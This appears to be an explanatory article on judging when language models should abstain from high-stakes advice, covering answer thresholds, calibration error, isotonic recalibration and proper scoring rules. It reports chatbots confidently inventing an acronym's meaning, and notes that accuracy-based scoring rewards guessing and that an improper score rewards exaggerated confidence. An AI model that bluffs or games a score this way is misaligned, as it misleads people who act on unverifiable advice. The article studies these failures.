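# Judging when AI models should abstain from high-stakes advice: calibration, scoring rules and risk-coverage curves

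## What abstaining is, and the rule for when to do it

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, replies to almost any question, whether or not it can answer correctly. A model abstains when it gives no substantive answer, either because its answer would be too likely to be wrong or because nobody could answer the question as asked. Researchers study abstention mainly as a defense against hallucination, in which a model presents a falsehood as fact. Abstention matters most in medicine, law and computer security, where people act on advice they cannot check and a wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer. A model that abstained on every question would avoid misleading people but would be no help to them, so the practical problem is deciding which questions it should abstain on.

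*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of chatbots failing to abstain. In November 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All were wrong (the letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain). None said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

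### Kinds of non-answer

"Abstention" often covers more than this. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, counts any refusal to answer and considers reasons for it in the query, the model and human values. That breadth suits a survey, but measuring whether a model abstains at the right times requires a narrower definition, because the right time depends on the reason for abstaining.

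A model abstains for lack of knowledge when, for example, someone asks whether a drug that reached the market last month interacts with an old blood thinner and it replies that it does not know. This differs from refusing on policy grounds. If someone asks which two common medicines would poison a relative without leaving a trace, the model may know the answer but declines because its developer does not allow the request. That decision does not depend on any estimate of the model's chance of being right. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, therefore leaves policy refusals to safety tests, because including them in a score for knowledge would confound it.

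Another user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and does not name the tablets. Some blood pressure tablets interact badly with ibuprofen and others much less so, so the useful reply is to ask which ones the user takes. The model is abstaining for now because the question lacks information, which the user may be able to supply in one more message.

A model defers when it abstains and passes the question on, for instance by forwarding the blood-thinner query to the pharmacist on duty. The outcome then also depends on how well the recipient answers. The recipient can be another machine. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

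A hedge such as "Probably fine, though I'm not certain" is still an answer, because the user can act on it and a grader can mark it right or wrong. Its wording conveys a level of confidence, which is useful only if answers with "probably" are right more often than answers with "possibly". Most scoring schemes ignore this stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues concede that their categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining leave no room for "I would guess". Long replies are also hard to score, because a page of advice can contain nine sound statements and one wrong dose. Ravikumar limits the proposed scoring to questions with a single discrete answer.

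### The payoff rule

For such questions the decision comes down to a short calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, let a wrong answer cost L points (the error penalty), and let abstaining earn 0. Write p for the chance that the model's answer is right, so that out of many answers with p = 0.8, about eight in ten are right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Its average payoff is therefore

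p − L(1 − p).

Answering is at least as good as silence when this is 0 or more. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) ≥ L, or

p ≥ t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The number t is the answer threshold. At exactly t the two choices are worth the same; the convention here is to answer.

| Error penalty L | Answer threshold t | Share of wrong answers at which answering breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
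| 3 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 requires multiplying the penalty L by eleven. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial products that look up documents before they answer, sets L at 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The products receive only the questions and are not told about the penalty, so the test measures how readily they abstain as shipped.

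A scorer who dislikes negative marks can create the same incentive with a reward. Give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a credit of t for abstaining. Answering now earns p on average and abstaining earns t for certain, so answering pays under the same condition as before. The two schemes are one scale in different units: subtract t from every score and divide by 1 − t, and the credits turn into the penalties. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues prefer the credit because it is simpler to understand. If silence earns 75% of the marks, one should guess only when more than 75% sure. (An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), pairs the threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, a slip, since its own formula t/(1 − t) gives 3.)

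*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses different units, awarding 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering is again worthwhile when p is above t. In Ravikumar's general form, the threshold is the gap between the scores for abstaining and for a wrong answer, divided by the gap between the scores for a right answer and for a wrong one. The three scores affect the decision only through this threshold.

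The arithmetic cannot supply L, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up passenger limit for an elevator. They also cite the December 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance for its models, which ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies only that L is greater than 0, so it is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 1. Needless abstention usually does some harm too, which the rule leaves out, and counting that harm lowers the threshold.

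### Chow's rule and negative marking

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea behind this rule to work that C. K. Chow published in 1957 on programs that sort inputs into classes. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections became the standard reference. In the usual statement of Chow's rule, a right classification has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1, and a rejection has some smaller penalty. The program should reject an input whenever its most probable class has a probability below 1 minus the penalty for rejection. This is the same threshold as in the payoff model above, where abstaining leaves the user 1 point worse off than a right answer and an error leaves the user 1 + L points worse off. The penalty for a rejection is thus 1/(1 + L) of the penalty for an error, and 1 − 1/(1 + L) equals L/(1 + L).

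Chow's version needs someone to put errors and rejections on one scale, which a hospital may be unable or unwilling to do. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, examined two ways around this. The hospital can set the highest error rate it will tolerate among the answers given and answer as many questions as possible, or it can set the share of questions it must answer and keep errors as low as possible. They proved that both goals lead to the same kind of policy, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a cut-off, abstain when it is above, and if necessary choose at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. A threshold on the chance of being right is therefore the correct form of the rule even for someone who never sets a value for L.

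Examiners have a similar scheme called formula scoring, which takes marks off for wrong answers. It has been in use since the early 1900s, according to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*. *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests*, an older teaching module that went online in 2025, explains the reasoning. On questions with C choices, someone guessing blindly gets, on average, one right for every C − 1 wrong, so the examiner subtracts W/(C − 1) from the number right, where W is the number wrong. A candidate with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a five-choice test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE among the tests that use or have used penalties of this general kind.

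These penalties are mild. Putting L = 1/(C − 1) into the formula for t gives t = 1/C, the success rate of a blind guess, so the penalty only cancels the expected gain from guessing blindly. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* describes a 200-question progress test that medical students in the Netherlands sit four times a year under this rule. The penalties run from 0.25 to 1 point depending on the number of choices, which puts the thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. A student who is 50% sure therefore loses nothing on average by answering, but few patients would want a drug prescribed with only a 50% chance of being the right one.

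Exams also show that when wrong answers are penalised, scores can reflect students' attitudes to risk as well as their knowledge. The progress tests let students choose a question mark instead of an answer without losing marks. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* describes how risk-averse students tend to choose it even when they know something useful, while bolder students answer more, so two students with the same knowledge can get different scores. Similarly, a model's readiness to answer may depend as much on its training and instructions as on its knowledge.

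### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer. It is the payoff model with L = 0 and t = 0, so any guess that might be right beats abstaining, and a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

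Ravikumar re-scored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, and the ranking changed substantially with L, the number of points lost for each wrong answer. GPT-4o came second on accuracy, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3 Haiku came last, with 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong, because it attempted only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. With L = 1, Haiku ranks above GPT-4o, scoring −14.5 per hundred questions to GPT-4o's −22.6. With L = 2, o1-preview, the most accurate of the eight, falls from first place to fifth.

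However, the payoff at one penalty doesn't show whether a model with a low total knows little, or knows a fair amount but abstains on the wrong questions. A program that never answers also scores 0, which beats all eight models at both penalties. A model's total is positive only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds t, and the best of the eight reached 47.0%.

A model can abstain at about the right rate and still abstain on the wrong problems. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between solving a math problem and delegating it. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, almost exactly the 81.8% that it could solve at least once in five attempts. It still made the wrong choice on 21% of them, because it kept some problems it could not solve and delegated others that it could. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each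 correct choice, chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

The rule above refers to p, which nobody can observe for a single answer. In practice, a model or a method built around it gives each answer a confidence score s between 0 and 1 as an estimate of p, and the system answers when s is at least t. Judging abstention therefore means judging s, which can be done in three ways. Calibration metrics test whether s is accurate, so that answers given at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Proper scoring rules test whether a user benefits from answering or abstaining according to s. Risk-coverage curves show whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, so Terven and colleagues treat learning a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold to it as separate operations.

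### Ten questions and three models

In an invented example, three models answer the same ten questions about drug interactions. They give identical answers, six right and four wrong, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in how confident they are.

| Question | Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| 2 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.998 |
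| 3 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.997 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| 5 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.994 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| 8 | right | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.992 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.991 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.990 |

Suppose the system shows an answer when its confidence is at least t and otherwise abstains. With L = 1, the threshold t is 0.50. Model A answers the first eight questions, six correctly and two incorrectly, and scores 6 − 2 = 4. Models B and C answer all ten and each score 6 − 4 = 2. With L = 3, the threshold rises to 0.75. A answers five questions and scores 4 − 3 = 1, B abstains on all ten, and C still answers all ten and scores 6 − 12 = −6. With L = 9, the threshold is 0.90, and A answers only the first three questions, all correctly.

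| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3 | 0 | −30 |

A scores higher when the penalty for an error is 9 points than when it is 3 because of question 4, where its answer is wrong and its confidence is 0.85. That is high enough for A to answer at L = 3, but at L = 9 it abstains. If A's confidences exactly matched its true chances of being right, its expected score would be about 3 points at L = 3 and 1.4 at L = 9. With ten questions, one unlucky answer is enough to reverse that order.

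B's figure of 0.60 matches its record of six right in ten, but B can't use it to choose among the questions and must answer all of them or none. C ranks the answers in the same order as A. At L = 9, a user who ignored C's numbers and kept only its three most confident answers would earn 3 points, the same as A, but would lose 30 points by taking the numbers at face value.

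## Calibration: does stated confidence match how often the model is right?

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence v it gives, a fraction v of its answers at that confidence are right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, explains that if the scores are calibrated, a user who knows only an answer's confidence can do no better than treat it as the true chance that the answer is right. Whatever the threshold t, the best use of the scores is then to answer whenever s is at least t.

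### The reliability diagram and the ECE

Evaluators sort answers into bins of similar confidence because few models give any exact confidence value often enough to check it separately. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps between accuracy and average confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers.

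For model A from the ten-question example, five bins of equal width give the following (the lowest bin is empty, and a score on a boundary goes into the upper bin):

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.00 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.650 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.030 |
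| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.898 | 0.80 | 0.098 | 0.049 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.114 with five bins. With two bins, the upper one holds eight answers with an average confidence of 0.7925 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the lower one holds two wrong answers with an average confidence of 0.35. The ECE is then 0.8 × 0.0425 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.104. If we keep five bins but put each boundary score (0.40, 0.60 and 0.80) in the bin below the boundary instead of the one above, the ECE rises to 0.204. Giving every answer its own bin makes it 0.326, even though the model's answers and confidence scores are the same.

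More data does not always fix this. Gopalan and Hu describe a case that translates easily to question answering. Half the questions are of a type the model always gets right, and half are of a type it always gets wrong. If the model gives 0.5 to all of them, it is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.501 to the first type and 0.499 to the second, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, although no user would notice the change. A binned estimate would then be about 0 with an odd number of bins and about 0.5 with an even number, because an even number puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two types.

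Small samples also push the ECE upward. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly and states a confidence of 0.60 each time. It will seldom get exactly six right, and over many such tests the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.12, which is more than model A's two-bin ECE. With 1,000 questions the average gap falls to about 0.012, but spreading the answers over many bins adds back some of the noise. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes a debiased estimator, which approximates the excess by simulation and subtracts it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests using the uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated models too often.

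Other estimators change how answers are grouped. Bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). Kernel estimators drop the bins and estimate accuracy at each confidence level from a weighted average of answers with similar confidence. In *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022), a kernel estimator converged to the true calibration error on synthetic data, while the binned estimator did not. *V-ECE* (2026) instead measures how much a loss falls when a mapping fitted on other answers corrects the confidence scores.

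Kernel methods still require a choice of how close confidence levels must be to count as "nearby". Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that no method, kernel-based or otherwise, can reliably estimate the ECE from a finite sample in general when confidence varies continuously. This is much less of a problem for a model that only gives a few round numbers, since each number can be its own bin. For other models, an ECE means little without the binning rule and the sample size.

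### What a good average can conceal

Model B gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Its ECE is therefore exactly zero under any binning, although its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Any model can get a zero ECE this way. Model C ranks its answers as well as A does but has the worst ECE of the three, about 0.39. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence, which C has and B lacks.

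A model can also look well calibrated on average when it is overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others. Suppose a legal assistant gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It gets 765 of 900 questions on federal law right (85%), but only 35 of 100 on the law of one small state. Overall it is right 800 times in 1,000 and looks perfectly calibrated, but people who ask about that state's law get wrong answers about two times in three. The same can happen with a rare disease or patients with an unusual medical history.

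Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each of a list of groups, which may overlap. The usual procedure finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest mismatch, based on both the size of the gap and the number of answers affected. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy and repeats until no large mismatch remains. Someone has to name the groups beforehand, and a group with few test answers gives an unreliable correction.

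Grouping answers by topic alone may be too coarse. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) corrected the confidence scores of the model Qwen3-8B by topic. Among computer-security answers with corrected scores between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. With an error penalty of 3, 76% confidence is just enough to justify answering, but answers that are right half the time lose an average of one point each.

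Fedorova and colleagues then added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Across four sets of questions, this lowered the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome) by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting by topic only. The method needs a stable statistical link between features of the reasoning and errors in the confidence scores, but the written reasoning need not faithfully reflect what the model computed.

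### Calibration measures built for decisions

The ECE treats a gap of 0.2 the same wherever it falls, but a user with a threshold cares only about gaps that change the decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example with rain forecasts. On half the days the forecast is 0.4 and it rains 20% of the time; on the other half it is 0.6 and it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change what they do. If these were a model's answers and the threshold were 0.75, the miscalibration would matter, because the user would discard answers marked 0.6 that are right 80% of the time, losing an average of 0.2 points on each.

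Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 could gain, per decision, from having the scores recalibrated. The CDL is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.1 is compatible with a CDL anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2.

The restriction on payoffs matters when wrong answers carry a large penalty. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two actions, trusting the scores loses at most the ECE compared with the best possible use of the same scores. Their scale assigns a loss of t to a wrong answer and 1 − t to withholding a right one. Multiplying by 1 + L turns these losses into the payoff rule's L and 1, so the bound in points per question is (1 + L) × ECE. If the ECE is 0.01, the bound is 0.02 points when L = 1 and 1 point when L = 99.

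A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be badly overconfident in the answers it shows users. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, giving 980 of the answers a confidence of 0.60 and getting 588 of them right, which is perfect calibration. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.99 but gets only ten right. Its ECE is 0.02 × 0.49, or 0.0098, which most evaluators would call very good. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses L = 99, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.99, so the system shows only those 20 answers and scores 10 − 990 = −980. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0. The ECE weights each group by its share of all answers, so the few that clear a high threshold have little effect on it, even though they are the only ones the user sees.

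U-calibration gives a weaker guarantee. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) compare a forecaster with one who always gives the overall average. The U-calibration error is the forecaster's largest shortfall under any bounded proper scoring rule. If it is small, no user who trusts the forecasts does much worse than by acting on the average alone. Hu and Wu point out that a miscalibrated forecaster can still have a U-calibration error of zero. This happens, for example, when a model gives 0.75 to answers that are always right and 0.25 to answers that are always wrong. A user who accepts only answers given at least 0.9 would discard all the right ones.

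CDL shares the ECE's practical weakness. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that CDL is intractable to estimate from samples unless one restricts the corrections that the user might apply. One natural restriction is to allow only corrections that never reverse the order of two scores. Rossellini and colleagues' cutoff calibration error suits that case and needs no bins. For every interval of confidence, it takes the difference between the number of right answers and the sum of the confidences, divides it by the total number of answers, and keeps the largest result. For model A the worst interval runs from 0.30 to 0.85, where seven answers have confidences adding up to 4.2 and three are right, so the error is 1.2/10 = 0.12. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap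 Regret* (2026) each present another measure meant to be measurable from data while still limiting what users can lose.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the letter B can serve as its confidence in B. Confidence in a free-text answer is harder to measure, because the same answer can be worded many ways and the probability of any exact sentence falls as the sentence gets longer. Training can also distort these probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training favors confident replies.

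Another method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree in meaning as the confidence. If eight of ten name the same drug, the confidence is 0.8. This works poorly when a question has several right answers, as a request for a suitable painkiller often would. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives an example in which the replies vary among correct answers and the estimated confidence drops to 0.3, so the method flags a reliable model as unreliable.

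The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. This takes only one reply and no access to the model's internals, but the numbers are mostly too high. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports stated confidence from twelve models. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.026 to 0.142 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and from 0.49 to 0.84 on SimpleQA. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.035 and an accuracy of 91.3% on MedQA, compared with 0.705 and 21.4% on SimpleQA. A model that stated about 0.9 for every question would produce similar figures, so GPT-4o's low ECE on MedQA is weak evidence that it knows when it is wrong. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each lowered the ECE on SimpleQA with little effect on accuracy.

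All these checks depend on grading the answers accurately. A program can compare a letter or a number with the key, but free text needs a judge. For SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each answer with the reference answer and had it decide whether they matched. People checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. Zero errors in 200 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would matter when testing a threshold of 0.99, where only 1% of the answers may be wrong.

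### Recalibration by isotonic regression

If a model's confidence scores are consistently too high, they can be corrected without changing the model. Isotonic regression uses a set of answers marked right or wrong to find the mapping from old scores to new ones that has the smallest squared error and never gives a higher old score a lower new one. The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence and uses each outcome, 1 for right or 0 for wrong, as the initial estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and averages their outcomes, repeating this until the estimates never fall.

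For model A, sorted from least to most confident, the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Merging gives these new scores:

| Old confidence | Outcomes | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40 | wrong, wrong | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.60 | right, wrong | 0.50 |
| 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 | right, right, wrong | 0.67 |
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | right, right, right | 1 |

Model C's right and wrong answers are in the same order as A's, so it gets the same new scores and is no longer overconfident. Model B has only one score, which stays at 0.60. Fitting to few answers can produce unjustified scores, such as the table's confidence of 1 based on three right answers. Evaluators therefore fit the mapping on one set of questions and test it on another.

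Wu and colleagues used 1,000 SimpleQA questions for each purpose. The ECE fell from 0.681 to 0.015 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.886 to 0.036 for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-oss-120B, 50 questions lowered the ECE to 0.063, about as low as 1,000 did, but ten left it at 0.239. However, a low ECE after recalibration can be the same kind of success as model B's. When a model is right on fewer than a fifth of the questions, mapping nearly every score to its low overall accuracy is enough to achieve it.

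Gopalan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, pool adjacent violators finds a single mapping that does as well as any other order-preserving one under every proper scoring rule. A hospital and a search engine with very different thresholds could therefore share the same corrected scores. Platt scaling, a common alternative that fits an S-shaped curve, has no such guarantee, and Rossellini and colleagues construct a case where its cutoff calibration error stays large however much data there is. The guarantee for pool adjacent violators covers only questions like those used for fitting, so a mapping learned on trivia may be wrong for drug interactions.

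### What models learn from calibration training

Developers can also train the model itself to state its confidence more accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier-score term to the usual reward for a correct answer, so the model earns more when its stated confidence is accurate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), badly designed rewards made models less accurate than training for accuracy alone did, mainly on the harder questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a preliminary stage in which the model learns to attach low confidence to its wrong responses without learning to imitate the reasoning in them.

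We cannot tell from better scores after training what a model has learned to detect. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would put on the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Part of that gain may come from a change of method, since the researchers used the models' stated confidence before training but read confidence from their internal activity afterwards.

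They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly across the options. A model that always picks the same wrong option has high consistency and an accuracy near zero. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on medical questions, its confidence correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many of the questions it reliably got wrong, and never fell below 25%, the success rate of a blind guess. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

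Much of the difference came from how far the test questions were from the training questions. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence tracked their accuracy on arithmetic, but on science and medicine it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how consistent its answer is on any question, but can judge how often it is right only on topics where it was trained to. It may be unable to distinguish a consistent wrong answer from a consistent right one. An abstention threshold based on such a score will catch questions on which the model's answers vary but miss its consistent mistakes.

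The experiment used fairly small models, compressed to save memory, which answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently. Other work also casts doubt on how much self-knowledge these scores contain. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) finds that a model's stated estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to report their internal confidence faithfully, and notes that researchers usually estimate this from the consistency of repeated answers. A model that gives the same wrong drug dose every time could therefore report 0.95 confidence in it and still count as perfectly faithful.

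## Proper scoring rules: rewarding a model for reporting what it believes

Model B reaches an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, so a low calibration error does not prove that a model's confidence is useful. A scoring rule instead grades each answer separately, using its confidence s and whether it was right, then averages the grades. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an answer has a chance p of being right can expect the best score by reporting s = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

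A proper score depends on whether the belief is accurate as well as on whether the forecaster reports it honestly. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong drug dose, it scores badly on that answer, even if 0.95 is what it believes.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The oldest of these scores comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop US Weather Bureau forecasters from "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected in order to earn a better grade. He proposed scoring forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. His version adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version used here includes only the squared difference for the answer being right, so it runs from 0 to 1.

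The proof that it is proper takes two lines. If the chance of being right is p and the model reports s, the expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²
= (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's report, s, does not affect p(1 − p), and (s − p)² is zero only when s = p. Since lower scores are better, the model gets its best expected score only by reporting p, the probability it believes.

The absolute difference between s and the outcome, unlike the squared difference, is an improper score. Its expected value is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, which equals p + (1 − 2p)s. Lower scores are better, and when p is above 0.5 the expected score falls as s rises, so the best report is 1. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected score is 0.42 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

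On the ten drug questions, this linear score is 0.326 for A, 0.480 for B and 0.400 for C, so C beats B by being very overconfident. A's score is also its ECE when every answer has its own bin. Wu and colleagues use the same quantity as an "unbinned calibration error" in one comparison, but a model can lower it by exaggerating its beliefs.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a starker example. Someone draws one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue one. A forecaster who gives each color a probability of 1/3 is off by a total of 4/3 across the three colors, whichever ball is drawn. A forecaster who absurdly gives each color 0 is off by a total of 1, and so scores better. If the differences are squared before they are added, the totals become 2/3 and 1, and the sensible forecaster scores better.

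Good himself proposed the logarithmic score. Written as a loss, it is −ln s for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to s is (s − p)/(s(1 − s)), which is negative when s is below p and positive when it is above, so the minimum is again at s = p. The two scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer given at 0.99 confidence has a loss of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 0.999 the losses are 1.00 and 6.9, and at 1 the logarithmic loss is infinite.

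There are infinitely many other proper scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general description of them in 1956, and Leonard Savage with using them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of Savage's result, in which any curve G(p) that bends upward between 0 and 1 defines a proper score. A forecaster who reports s is scored using the tangent to the curve at p = s. The score is the tangent's height at 1 if the answer is right and its height at 0 if it is wrong, so the expected score is its height at p, the true probability that the answer is right. The tangent touches the curve at s and never rises above it, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, s = p. An honest forecaster's expected score is therefore G(p). Every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome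 has this form, apart from some technical exceptions.

### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score of a set of answers splits into three parts. Suppose the answers fall into groups, each with a single confidence sₖ and an accuracy aₖ, and let a be the accuracy over all answers. Weighting each group by its number of answers,

Brier score = average of (sₖ − aₖ)² − average of (aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

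The first average measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, is large when some groups of answers are nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. A user needs this difference to decide which answers to accept and which to discard. The last term is the score of a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as B does.

A and C give each confidence only once, so grouping by exact confidence would be uninformative. Instead, we group by the corrected scores from isotonic regression in the previous section. Miscalibration is then how much the Brier score falls when the corrected scores replace the original ones, and resolution is how far the resulting Brier score is below B's 0.240.

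| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | a(1 − a) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.051 | 0.123 | 0.240 | 0.168 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.277 | 0.123 | 0.240 | 0.394 |

A and C have the same resolution, so they differ only in calibration. The resolution figures are too favorable because the correction was derived from and tested on the same ten answers.

Brier anticipated the distinction. He wrote that how often a forecaster used each probability mattered, as well as how closely the forecasts matched observed frequencies, and that the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 or 1. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

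### From one threshold to all of them

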